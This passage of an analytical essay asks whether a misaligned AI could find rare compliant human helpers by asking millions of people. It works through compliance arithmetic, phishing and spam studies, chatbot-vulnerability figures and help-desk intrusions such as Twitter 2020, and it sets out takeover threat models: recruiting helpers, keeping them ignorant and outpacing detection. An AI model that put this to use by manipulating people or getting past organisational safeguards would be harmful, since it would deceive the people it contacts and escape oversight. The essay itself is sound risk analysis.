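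The more recent experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues don't settle whether an AI can persuade people to act against their interests, because people give up almost nothing by agreeing with a policy or signing a petition. But even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such persuasion is difficult, the clerk who confirms her password is no safer, since she doesn't think she is acting against her interests.

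Their case depends more on the safeguards around the clerk. An AI asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they wouldn't rely on the AI to refuse. They would rather rely on filters that catch the message, browsers that block the fake website and operating systems that prevent unauthorised access. They also recommend "least privilege", the rule that people and programs should have only the access their work requires. Under that rule, the clerk's password might open her own files but not the payroll.

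Other measures limit the damage if all of this fails. Automatic cut-offs can halt a system when it passes a safety limit, and designers can make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defences to help against a misaligned AI, along with existing safeguards such as financial controls. This seems right, at least for financial controls, because a rule that two people must approve a large payment works equally well whether a criminal or an AI asks for the money.

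The obvious reply is that many organisations don't follow good practice, and an attacker can look for them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, so it's a mistake to infer that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Defences against human phishing attackers took decades to develop, and defenders might not have that long against AI.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, partly concede the point. They want a broad range of defences, but call resilience "the most neglected component today" and think institutions need serious reform. They also argue that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on the speed of human and organisational change than on progress in AI itself. They are probably right, but slow organisations are also slow to defend themselves. A bank that takes five years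 to adopt a useful AI system may take just as long to fix a weak payment check.

Real network intrusions are the best evidence on whether a few compliant people are enough. They can show how often deceiving one employee led to the loss of a whole network, which safeguards stopped the other attacks, and how long the victims took to recover.

### Where the two sides part

The persuasion ceiling matters surprisingly little to most of these objections. Caplan could be right that no ten words would make him kill himself, and an AI could still find someone to rent it a server. The two sides really part on five other points:

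1. Whether rare compliance reaches useful people. Sceptics doubt that the people who say yes will often be the ones with access or authority. Their opponents expect an AI to ask enough people, or to work its way up from less useful helpers to more useful ones.
2. Whether one deceived person opens a whole system. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other safeguards to contain the mistake, and their critics expect an attacker to find places where the safeguards are missing.
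3. Whether an AI can keep its helpers ignorant. Lee thinks workers would guess what they were building. Yudkowsky's man with the beaker never finds out, but he has only one small job to do.
4. Whether detection outpaces gain. Each new helper may bring the AI more money or access, and may also report it. The sceptics need the reports to arrive, and people to act on them, before the AI has become too strong to stop.
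5. Whether resources turn into control. An AI might steal a fortune and break into thousands of networks, yet still be unable to make anyone obey it once people knew what it was.

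## How rare compliance adds up over millions of conversations

A persuader who nearly always fails can still expect some successes after asking enough people. If the persuader asks N people and each complies with probability p, the expected number who comply is Np. If one person in a million would run a dubious errand for a stranger, an AI that asked ten million people could expect ten helpers.

An expected number is only an average, and an unlucky AI could get none. Each person refuses with probability 1 − p. If everyone decides independently, the chance that all N refuse is (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one complies is

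1 − (1 − p)^N

If each person has a one-in-a-million chance of complying, an AI that asks a million people will find one on average, but has only a 63% chance of finding any. If it asks ten million, the chance of finding no one falls to about 1 in 22,000.

To be 95% sure of finding at least one helper, the AI needs (1 − p)^N to be 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−Np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the AI has to ask about 3/p people, or three million in this example. For a 95% chance of at least three helpers, N is about 6.3/p, which is only about twice as many people.

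### Helpers who can do something useful

Most people who agreed to run an errand for a stranger would have nothing the AI badly needed. The share q who are in a useful position depends heavily on what the AI needs. The expected number of useful helpers is Npq, and the AI has to ask about 3/(pq) people to be 95% sure of finding at least one.

| What the AI is looking for | p | q | People to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
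| Anyone at all | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 3 million |
| Someone with rare access | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300 billion |
| Someone with rare access, for an easier request | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300 million |
| One of 200 people who all have access | 1.5% | 1 | 200 |

An AI that needed to ask 300 billion people for help couldn't, because the world has only a little over eight billion. If one person in 100,000 has the necessary access, about 80,000 people have it. At a compliance rate of one in a million, the AI could ask all of them and expect 0.08 helpers. So for some requests, an AI can't count on finding a helper even if it asks everyone.

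If the request is easier and one person in a thousand complies, 300 million people are enough. The most popular chatbot has more users than that each week.

Choosing targets reduces the numbers much further, but each target then has to be fairly easy to win over. For a 95% chance of winning over at least one person, p has to be about 1.5% with 200 people who all have access, about 14% with twenty, and 95% with one, which is Caplan's question about the ten words. A limit on how persuasive anyone can be therefore matters much more to an AI with a short list than to one looking for anybody. If p for the 200 were 0.1%, the AI's chance of winning over even one of them would be about 18%.

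These calculations also assume that people with access are as likely to comply as everyone else. They may well be less likely, since employers vet and train people who handle dangerous or valuable things. In that case, q is lower among people who comply than in the population as a whole, and the AI has to ask even more people.

### When people don't decide independently

The formula assumes that each refusal is independent of the others, but a single spam filter can block every copy of a message. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a filter blocks all of the AI's messages. The AI's chance of finding a helper is then at most 60%, however many people it writes to. The expected number of helpers doesn't show this limit, because it falls only from ten to six.

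An AI could write a different message to each person, which would make the messages harder to filter. But they might still come from one set of accounts, or from one company's model, which the company could change for everyone at once.

People also learn, so a fraud that works on a few thousand strangers may not work on a few hundred million. Suppose p starts at one in a million and halves with every million people asked, because word gets around. The first million yield one expected helper, the next million half a helper, and the expected total never reaches two, however many people the AI asks.

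The best-documented case of asking on this scale comes from *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), which measured how many people bought something after receiving spam. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed some of its messages to link to a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy. They counted a sale when a visitor reached the purchase page, and took nobody's money.

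Over 26 days the network aimed about 348 million of these messages at 214 million different addresses, which led to 28 sales. That is one sale for every 12.4 million messages, or one for every 7.6 million addresses. The second figure is the better one here because N is a number of people, not messages.

Hardly any of the people at those addresses had a chance to refuse, though. Mail servers accepted less than a quarter of the messages, and spam filters then caught most of those. Of the messages sent to the researchers' own test accounts, about seven in 100,000 reached the inbox at Gmail and none did at Hotmail. Only 10,522 people visited the pharmacy, and one in 376 of those went on to the purchase page. Getting past the filters would have helped far more than a more charming sales pitch. An AI that people already choose to talk to doesn't have to get past a spam filter to reach them.

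The response rate also depended heavily on the request. Storm sent other messages, disguised as electronic postcards or April Fool jokes, that invited people to download and run a program. About one in 230,000 of these messages succeeded, more than fifty times the rate for the pharmacy, and each success would have given the spammers another computer to send from. Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against using their rates in any other context. Anyone estimating p for an AI should take that warning seriously, because a rate for one request can be wrong by a factor of fifty for another, even with the same sender in the same year.

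### What a wasted conversation costs

The 28 sales would have brought in $2,732. Sending that much spam at the going rate would have cost over $25,000, so Kanich and colleagues suspected that the people selling the pills also ran the network. A tiny compliance rate is only worth pursuing if each request costs very little to send.

In many frauds the message itself costs almost nothing and the work begins when somebody answers. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, uses this to explain why fraudsters tell such ridiculous stories. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, divides the population into viable victims, who will eventually pay, and everyone else. The fraudster's expected return for each person who gets the message is

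d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C

Here d is the density of viable victims, meaning their share of the population. t is the share of viable victims who respond, and f is the share of other people who respond. G is the net gain from a victim, and C is the cost of a conversation that fails. A viable victim must be willing to pay and have money that the fraudster can get, so d is roughly p times q.

Suppose the message attracts both groups equally, so that t = f. The fraudster then breaks even when dG equals (1 − d)C, which gives

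d = C / (G + C)

If a victim is worth $2,000 and a wasted conversation costs $20 of somebody's time, a scammer needs at least one viable victim in every 101 people to break even. If an AI conducts the conversation for two cents, he needs only one in about 100,000. Cutting the cost of a conversation by a factor of a thousand makes it profitable to look for people who are nearly a thousand times rarer.

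A fraudster who pays $20 to pursue each reply has to keep sceptics from replying, and an absurd story puts them off. Herley cites a website's collection of scam emails, 51% of which mentioned Nigeria, although by 2011 Google was suggesting "Nigerian scam" to anyone who typed in the country's name. Most people laugh at the email and delete it, and those who answer are much more likely to pay.

In an invented example, a fraudster emails a million people, 100 of whom are viable. A plausible story draws replies from 80 of the 100, but also from 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. At $20 a conversation, he makes $160,000 from his victims and loses $200,000 on the rest. An absurd story draws replies from only 40 viable people and 100 others, so he makes $80,000 and loses $2,000. If each conversation cost two cents instead, the plausible story would lose only $200 on the others and earn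 about twice as much as the absurd one.

If Herley's explanation is right, AI fraudsters will have less reason to send ridiculous emails, and people who rely on spotting them will be less safe. Herley inferred the explanation from the arithmetic and did not test it by sending both ridiculous and plausible emails, but it fits the behaviour of fraudsters, who had good reason to find out what worked.

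Cheap conversations also reduce what a fraudster loses to bad luck. In one of Herley's examples, a fraudster finds one victim per thousand attempts on average and spends $20 on each attempt. He has a 37% chance of finding nobody in his first thousand attempts, which would leave him $20,000 poorer and may reasonably make him doubt the scheme. At two cents an attempt, the same bad luck would cost him $20. An AI could hold a million such conversations for $20,000 and expect to find about a thousand victims.

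But the two cents covers only the conversation. Herley notes that criminals can steal millions of passwords, but to empty the accounts they must recruit and manage people to move the money. An AI that had to stay hidden would also have to account for the risk that a wasted conversation led to someone reporting it, which could easily cost it more than $20.

A persuader could save effort by working out in advance who will comply, but Herley shows that this gets very difficult when victims are rare. In one example, there are 2,000 viable victims among 200 million people, and each is worth a hundred times the cost of an attempt. The fraudster judges well, rating a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. His most profitable strategy still reaches only 80 of the 2,000, because pursuing the others would mean paying for too many failed attempts. To judge better, he would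 need to learn from many past victims, but he has few because victims are rare.

Psychological tests may not help an AI much in finding people who are easy to persuade. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used a questionnaire designed to measure susceptibility to persuasion, but within each experiment, participants' scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to whether the AI persuaded them. People inclined to think hard were somewhat harder to persuade, but experts in the subject under discussion were not. A chatbot with a year of someone's private conversations would have much more information than a questionnaire provides. It might also not need to choose whom to target if it could talk to everybody.

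### How many chatbot users are vulnerable

Companies that run chatbots have begun to publish figures on users in a fragile state. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Platformer calculated that, for a service with 800 million weekly users, these rates amount to 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in the second.

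Both figures are uncertain, because almost any test for something rare will also flag people who don't have it. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged only one healthy user in 2,000, those mistakes would account for 0.05% of users, or most of the 0.07%. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and that its estimates may change substantially.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at conversations instead of users. It used AI models to screen and rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over the user's decisions. The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, in about one conversation in 1,300. In about one in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as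 an acute crisis.

They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a distorted view of reality, and in 0.018%, or about one in 5,600, the user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't always go back to tell it. But one troubled person can have dozens of conversations in a week, so these percentages can't be read as shares of users.

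These rates measure vulnerability, not how many people would carry out an AI's plan, so they should not be used as p in the formula. Sharma and colleagues found that beliefs were most often at risk because Claude agreed too readily with what the user already thought, and that users commonly sought out this agreement and built on it. The user was usually leading the conversation. Someone whose chatbot has confirmed his belief that he is a prophet has not agreed to carry out tasks for it, and might be very unreliable if he did.

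The users who came closest to obedience called the AI "Master" or something similar and asked its permission for basic decisions. Severe cases were much rarer than severe vulnerability, but still made up more than one conversation in 10,000. Some may have been role-play, and these users chose to treat the AI as a master when it wasn't trying to get anything from them.

The real compliance rate could also be higher than any of these figures. Plenty of healthy people would collect a parcel for $50. Emotional attachment hardly matters for a request like that, and p might be several per cent.

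Attachment matters more when a sensible person would refuse the request, but then the compliance rate q becomes a problem again. Suppose that one in 100,000 of the 1.2 million attached users has some rare kind of access, as in the population at large. That is twelve people. For a 95% chance that at least one of them complies, each would need to have about a 22% chance of complying, which is high even for attached users. If the AI needed something that one person in a thousand could provide, such as a login at a company of moderate interest, it would have 1,200 people to try, and a compliance rate of 0.25% would give it the same 95% chance.

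### Why averages can't settle it

Experiments on AI persuasion have involved tens of thousands of people, but they mostly report averages, which don't show whether a few people are especially susceptible. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people five to ten months after they had discussed British policy with an AI, and found that the AI's average effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale.

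An average shift of about two points could mean that everyone moved by two points, which would give the AI almost no lasting power over anybody. It could also mean that the AI converted 2% of people, moving them a hundred points from total disagreement to total agreement, and didn't move the other 98% at all. The truth is surely somewhere in between, but the average is the same in both cases, and the few-people argument depends entirely on which one is closer to the truth.

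The same is true of the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which had nearly 77,000 participants. The best model shifted average opinion by nearly 12 points, and giving the models personal information about the participants added only about 0.4 points. This is good evidence that personalised messages won't swing an election by themselves, but weaker evidence that they don't strongly affect a few people. The average would also rise by 0.4 points if personalisation moved 1% of people by forty points and had no effect on the rest.

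Researchers with the original data could rule out the more extreme possibilities by looking at how far each person moved. If 2% of 77,000 people had swung from one end of the scale to the other, those roughly 1,500 people would be easy to find. A control group would show how many people move that far anyway, because they click carelessly or change their minds on their own.

The rarer a reaction is, the more people a study needs to rule it out. If none of N people reacts that way, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/N. So even if all 77,000 participants had talked to a persuasive AI and none had become a devotee, the rate could still be as high as one in 26,000, or about 31,000 devotees among 800 million users.

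Measuring what people do instead of what they think helps only partly. In their 2026 work on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues had participants talk with either an AI or a professional fundraiser, then let them donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

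The researchers also reported the share of people who gave and the average gift among donors separately, which is more informative than the overall average. The share who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the fundraisers, and the average gift among donors was 13 pence higher. Most of the AI's lead therefore came from larger gifts from people who would have given something anyway.

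But nobody could give more than £1, so a participant ready to hand over her savings would have looked the same in the results as anyone else who gave a pound. About four and a half months later, when the participants received another £1, the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation. That may be reassuring about the typical donor, but it is weak evidence about an unusual one, and an AI that needs a helper to act only once doesn't need the effect to last.

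N is also limited by how many people will talk to the AI, which the formula leaves out. In the experiments on petitions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that all eight persuasion strategies worked about equally well, raising the share who signed by between 16 and 24 percentage points. They suggest that the main difficulty in practice may be getting people to engage, since their participants were paid to talk. An AI could easily send ten million messages, but to have ten million conversations it would need ten million people willing to talk. Popular chatbots already have them, so a misaligned AI inside such a product would have an advantage over an escaped one writing to strangers from a new account.

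### How to measure the few

In a useful experiment, people would be asked to do something harmless but inconvenient, such as spending an afternoon delivering a sealed envelope for someone they had met only online. Some would get the request from an AI that had talked to them for weeks, and others in a single plain message. The researchers would count the deliveries and the people who told somebody about the request, and would publish the whole range of responses, not only the average.

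The experiment would have to be very large. To show that fewer than one person in 10,000 would comply, researchers would need about 30,000 participants and no deliveries. To estimate a rate of one in 10,000 to within about 20%, they would need roughly a hundred deliveries, and so a million participants. Only the companies that run the largest chatbots could recruit that many. An ethics committee would also rightly object to an experiment designed to find the most suggestible people in a million and see how far they would go. With privacy protections like those Sharma and colleagues used, the companies could more easily search existing conversations for users who say they have quit a job, sent money or broken a rule because the chatbot suggested it.

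Testing people in important positions would take far fewer participants, because the compliance rate that matters is much higher. An AI with 200 suitable targets needs about 1.5% of them to comply. If none of 200 similar people complied in a trial, that would be enough to conclude that the rate is below 1.5%. Many employers already run a crude version of this trial by sending their staff fake phishing messages and counting how many click.

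## Whether someone in a large organization always clicks

If an employer sends a fake phishing email to 200 employees and each has a 2% chance of clicking the link, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. This is the arithmetic behind the common remark that somebody always clicks.

A 2% click rate is a reasonable assumption for a fairly dull message. According to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, the telecoms company Verizon found a median click rate of 1.4% in tests by email and 2% in tests by phone or text. At 1.4%, the chance of at least one click among 200 people is 94%. In a firm of twenty people with a 2% rate, it is only 33%, so the claim that someone always clicks is much more reliable for large organisations than small ones.

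### The San Diego trial

One of the largest and most careful tests took place at UC San Diego Health, a medical centre in California. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses eight months of phishing tests on 19,789 employees, including doctors, nurses and office staff. Each month, every employee received one of ten fake emails. The medical centre randomly assigned employees to five groups. In four of them, people who clicked saw a training page, which differed by group, and in the fifth they saw only an error message.

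About 10% of the employees clicked in the first month. By the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once, and hundreds of people who had ignored seven emails clicked on the last one.

Training lowered the average click rate by only 1.7 percentage points, and people who had recently taken the annual security course clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. One reason is that hardly anyone read the training pages, and more than half of visits ended within ten seconds. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

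The subject of the email mattered far more. Only 1.82% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. That seems too large a share of a hospital's staff to call a susceptible or gullible minority, and reading about changes to the vacation policy is a normal thing to do at work.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, reached the same conclusion about training in a large-scale reproduction, and an earlier study from ETH Zurich also found no benefit. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, had more encouraging results. Over a year, it followed about 1,300 employees of 20 companies with the same European owner. Anyone who fell for a test email had to complete a short course before going back to work. The share of test emails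 that fooled employees fell from 8.5% in January to about 4.2% in the last three months, and 64.5% of employees never fell for one.

This study had no untrained group, so the fall may have had other causes, such as less tempting emails later in the year. About 70% of those who failed once never failed again, which the researchers take as a sign that the training worked. But each person received about ten emails, and about 5% of emails succeeded. At that rate, about 78% of those who failed would do so only once if everyone were equally likely to fail and nobody learned anything.

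Even if the training did halve the rate, it would hardly affect whether somebody clicks. At 4.2%, a company with 200 employees should expect about eight clicks per email, and the chance that nobody clicks is about one in 5,000.

### The same people, or whoever is busy

The few-people argument depends partly on whether those who click are a fixed group of unusually trusting people or ordinary people having a bad day.

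If all the San Diego employees had been equally likely to click on a given email, roughly 65% would have clicked at least once, 25% at least twice and 1% at least four times. The real figures were 56%, 25.9% and 3.5%. Some people therefore seem more prone to clicking than others, since more people clicked often, and more never clicked, than chance would produce.

But the frequent clickers, those who clicked at least four times, made only about 15% of all the clicks, while people who clicked exactly once made about 30%. If the medical centre had identified its most trusting 3.5% in advance and taken away their email, most of the clicks would still have happened.

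Tóth and colleagues found that during periods of hiring, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but about a quarter of the failures. New employees don't yet know what a normal message from the personnel department looks like, but they learn within a few months. Busyness may explain much of the rest, but that is only a guess, because neither study measured how busy people were.

An organization would be easier to defend if the same employees clicked each time. The employer could use tests to find them and give them less access, and an attacker who wanted the head of finance would fail if the head of finance wasn't one of them. If the employees who click change from day to day, the head of finance will sometimes be among them, and an attacker who keeps trying will reach more and more of the staff. The evidence mostly favours a changing group, which supports the few-people argument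 because it means that people with valuable access are not reliably immune.

Inattention helps an AI only with requests that take a moment. A tired nurse might click on a link without thinking, but she wouldn't spend six months running a front company just because she was tired. For anything that takes longer, an AI would need people who were still willing after they had rested and thought it over.

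### Phishing emails written by AI

*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), first released in 2024, gave early evidence that AI could write good phishing emails. The experiment tested "spear phishing", which is phishing tailored to a particular person. Only 12% of people who received ordinary scam emails clicked, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts and 54% for emails researched and written entirely by AI. Help from a human raised the AI's figure only to 56%. There were just 101 participants, about 25 in each group, so the AI's true rate could easily have been 35% or 70%. The gap between the AI and the ordinary scams is too large to be a fluke, but the experiment was too small to establish whether AI does as well as the experts.

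Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test at TU Braunschweig, a German university, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent test emails to 7,741 staff. For 3,310 of them, a program searched the web for their email address, and AI models summarised what it found and wrote a personal message. A researcher wrote personal messages to another 100 people, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, one written by a human and the other by AI.

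| Type of email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by a human | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| Personal, written by AI | 10.0% |
| Personal, written by a human | 24.2% |

The AI's personal emails cost about three cents each. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect. Most of the generic emails went to people about whom the search had found nothing, and these people clicked less often than others who received the same emails. Among the 600 people who had public information and received a generic email, about 6% clicked. Personalisation raised the click rate by only about three-quarters compared with this group.

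The emails also differed in topic. The human's generic email was a password notice, which had worked poorly in San Diego too, while the AI's personal emails were mostly about conferences, collaborations and other university business. San Diego's vacation policy email, which was the same for everybody, drew three times as many clicks as the personal emails in Braunschweig. The two workforces are different, but a well-chosen topic may help a fraudster more than researching each victim.

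But the 10% may be lower than what a real attacker could achieve. The university had told its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and the researchers used small AI models that ran on a single graphics processor and were far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The handwritten emails drew more clicks, which shows that the AI emails could have been better, although with only 100 handwritten emails, their true click rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%.

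The people with the most public information about them clicked only about half as often as the other recipients of the AI's personalized emails. They may have been warier, but the AI also made poorer use of what it knew about them. It wrote in generalities when it had many facts about a person, whereas it repeated the facts when it had only a few.

Two other studies suggest that whether people click depends on whether the details fit. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers about their jobs and had an AI write phishing emails using the answers. The simplest emails mentioned only the workplace, and the most detailed could also draw on the person's duties, a colleague's name and a project they shared. With each of the three steps up in detail, the odds that people said they would click rose by 28%, so the odds were about twice as high for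 the most detailed emails as for the simplest. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The participants knew that the emails were fake, so their answers show what seemed plausible to them but not what they would do when busy at work.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had AI models write phishing emails based on 200 public Instagram accounts, and found that about ten posts per person were enough. People rated these emails as more convincing and less suspicious than real phishing emails. But a typical email contained only one or two true facts about the person, and most of the other names and places were made up. The researchers never sent the emails, so the account holders had no chance to notice the false details.

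A better email matters much more with a short list of targets than in a large workforce, where the chance that somebody clicks is already close to 100%. Among twenty people, the chance that at least one clicks is 56% at a click rate of 4%, 88% at 10%, and over 99% at the 24% that the human author achieved. An AI that wrote as well as that human could expect at least one click from a list of twenty people, much as today's fraudsters can from a whole company.

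### From a click to harm

Both large experiments counted a click as a failure, but a click alone often does no damage. In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Tegawende (2026) note that security software checks links and blocks automatic downloads, so an attacker usually needs the victim to also do something else, such as type a password into a fake login page. They asked 40 AI models to build imitation websites. None refused, though many produced nothing that worked. OpenAI's models made the best copies.

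Suppose an email meant to steal passwords reaches all 200 employees of a company. The percentages in this table are invented, but the steps are the usual ones in such an attack.

| Step | What can stop it | Chance of success | Expected number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee clicks | Suspicion, or a browser that blocks the site | 2% | 4 |
| The employee enters a password | Noticing the wrong web address, or a password manager that won't fill it in | 40% | 1.6 |
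| The intruder passes the second login check | A security key that works only with the real site | 20% | 0.32 |
| The intruder gets from the account to something valuable | Limited access, separated networks, or staff who spot the intruder | 25% | 0.08 |

The chance of at least one click is 98%, but the chance that the email leads to serious harm is only about 8%. Most of the difference comes from measures that work even when an employee is fooled. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the researchers would rather employers spend money on two of these, second login checks and password managers, than on training. A second login check can also fail, since an employee who types a one-time code into a fake page gives it away along with the password.

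An email may also never arrive. For both experiments, the spam filters were set to let the test emails through. In San Diego, somebody twice got this setting wrong for one group of employees, and Microsoft's filter quarantined nearly all the test emails sent to them. But when the researchers in Braunschweig tested their university's filter, it flagged only one of 3,949 emails. Filters may therefore help less against AI-written emails, at least until someone notices a pattern. Czybik and colleagues say the names of their invented senders would have been enough to block the whole campaign.

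If the steps were independent for each employee, a large enough company would be very likely to suffer serious harm whatever it did. With 20,000 employees, the invented figures give a 99.97% chance. But a login check, like a spam filter, can protect everyone at once, because employees of the same company usually log in through the same system. Suppose half of all companies use a second check that a fake page can't get past, and the rest use one that fails 40% of the time. The average failure rate is still 20%, but an attacker who picks a company at random has at most a 50% chance of getting in this way, however many people work there.

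Many organisations don't have such a safeguard. Breaches often begin at a supplier. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that only 23% of the suppliers it examined had fully fixed second login checks that were missing or badly set up on their cloud accounts. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the Braunschweig study, advises organisations to assume that phishing will eventually compromise some accounts and to focus on limiting the damage.

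### How often real breaches begin this way

Tóth and colleagues repeat a US government agency's figure that more than 90% of successful cyberattacks begin with phishing. Verizon's report, which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mostly from 2025, gives a much lower figure. Among breaches with a known entry point, excluding employees' own mistakes and misuse, attackers got in through phishing in 16% of cases, software flaws in 31%, and stolen or guessed passwords in 13%. Another 6% began with a more elaborate invented story, often told over the phone, and such calls to company help desks have led to some of the most damaging intrusions.

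The 16% may understate the role of phishing, since some of the stolen passwords probably came from earlier phishing emails. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, attackers misused login details at some point in 39% of the breaches in Verizon's data. Phishing's share also depends on whose cases are counted. Cisco Talos, a security group that helps organisations respond to attacks, found that attackers got in through phishing in over a third of its early 2026 cases where it could identify the method, though software flaws had been more common in the two previous quarters.

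We can't tell from these figures how many clicks lead to a breach, because nobody counts the clicks that came to nothing. Verizon's 16% amounts to roughly 3,000 breaches, while Francia and colleagues cite a count of just over a million phishing attacks in the first three months of 2025. Dividing one number by the other would be misleading, because many of those attacks targeted private individuals and Verizon doesn't hear about every breach. But clicks probably don't usually lead to disaster, because a medical centre where 10% of the staff click on a typical test email could hardly stay open if they did.

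The near-certainty of a click is therefore good evidence that an AI could get somebody in almost any large organisation to make a small mistake, but weak evidence that it could get into the particular organisation it wanted. An attacker that doesn't mind which organisation it gets into has a much better chance of succeeding. With the invented figures, an AI that emailed everyone at 1,000 companies of 200 people could expect to do serious harm at about 77 of them, and at three cents an email it would spend $6,000.

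## What one deceived employee gives an intruder

A help desk can undo most of the safeguards that keep a stolen password from doing harm. Its staff restore access for employees locked out of their accounts. Someone who has lost her phone or forgotten her password can't prove who she is in the usual way, so the staff have to rely on something else, such as an employee number or a date of birth, which a stranger may be able to find or buy. Nearly all callers are honest and in a hurry, so a worker who doubted every one would mostly be obstructing colleagues.

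Intruders exploit this by calling the help desk and pretending to be an employee, or by calling an employee and pretending to be the help desk.

### Twitter in July 2020

In July 2020 a small group led by a 17-year-old took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk and others. They used the accounts to promise that anyone who sent bitcoin would get twice as much back. The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) investigated because the group had also hijacked the accounts of cryptocurrency companies that DFS regulates.

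TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure* quotes the department's account of the calls. The callers said they were from Twitter's IT help desk and were responding to a problem with the VPN, the software that connected staff at home to the company's network. Staff had recently switched to remote work and often did have trouble with the VPN. The callers directed employees to a copy of the login page and entered whatever the employees typed into the real one. This triggered a request to confirm the login, and some employees confirmed it.

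Four Twitter employees gave away their login details, according to Cooley's *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release* (2020), and the investigators found no evidence that anyone had helped knowingly. The first employee couldn't use the internal tools for managing people's accounts, but the attackers used that login to read internal web pages about how Twitter worked, then went after employees who did have the tools. According to Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020), the attackers targeted 130 accounts, tweeted from 45, read the private messages of 36 and downloaded the data of seven.

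That first employee's login helped the attackers work out whom to deceive next, though in the arithmetic of rare compliance the employee would have counted as a compliant person in a useless position. The useful-position share, q, can therefore understate what an intruder gets from ordinary employees, at least in a company where those employees can look up a great deal. This is good evidence for the few-people argument, which often relies on unimportant helpers leading to more important ones.

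Some employees didn't believe the callers and reported them to Twitter's fraud team, but this didn't stop the attack. According to TechTarget, the investigators' report did not establish what the team did in response.

The attackers made little money. *Director of Public Prosecutions v Joseph James O'Connor & Ors* (Hill, 2025), a High Court judgment about one of the group, reports that people sent them 12.86 bitcoin in 426 transfers. That was worth about $118,000 at the time, or less than $300 a transfer. The attackers would have made more if cryptocurrency companies had not blocked thousands of other transactions, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *New York DFS Calls for Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (2020) describes. They had got past Twitter's safeguards, but they hadn't deceived anyone at those companies.

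### Callers who pretend to be employees

In September 2023 someone reportedly called the help desk of MGM Resorts, a casino and hotel company, and posed as an employee. This account is less certain than the one of the Twitter case, because it comes from press reports rather than a regulator's investigation. The consequences are better documented. Many hotel and casino services stopped working, and the company expected to lose about $100 million in profit (Palmeri, 2023, *MGM Resort's devastating computer hacking*).

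MGM Resorts gave the same figure for lost operating earnings in its own filing and put occupancy that September at 88%, down from 93% a year earlier. It did not expect a material effect on its results for the year. Occupancy in Las Vegas was back to 95% in October, according to CoStar's *MGM Resorts achieves regional rate revenue records despite cyberattack setback*.

Intruders also got into Caesars Entertainment, another casino company, at about the same time. Caesars reportedly paid them a ransom of about $15 million. Its casinos and gambling apps were not disrupted, according to S&P Global's *What We've Learned About Cybersecurity Risk Following Recent Attacks* (2023).

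A month earlier, the victim had been the bleach maker Clorox. Clorox has sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, for $380 million. The Record reported that Clorox alleges Cognizant's staff repeatedly gave login details to the hackers and ignored its rules for resetting passwords. According to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*, the intruders then disabled security tools and copied sensitive files. Clorox had to pause manufacturing and process orders by hand for weeks.

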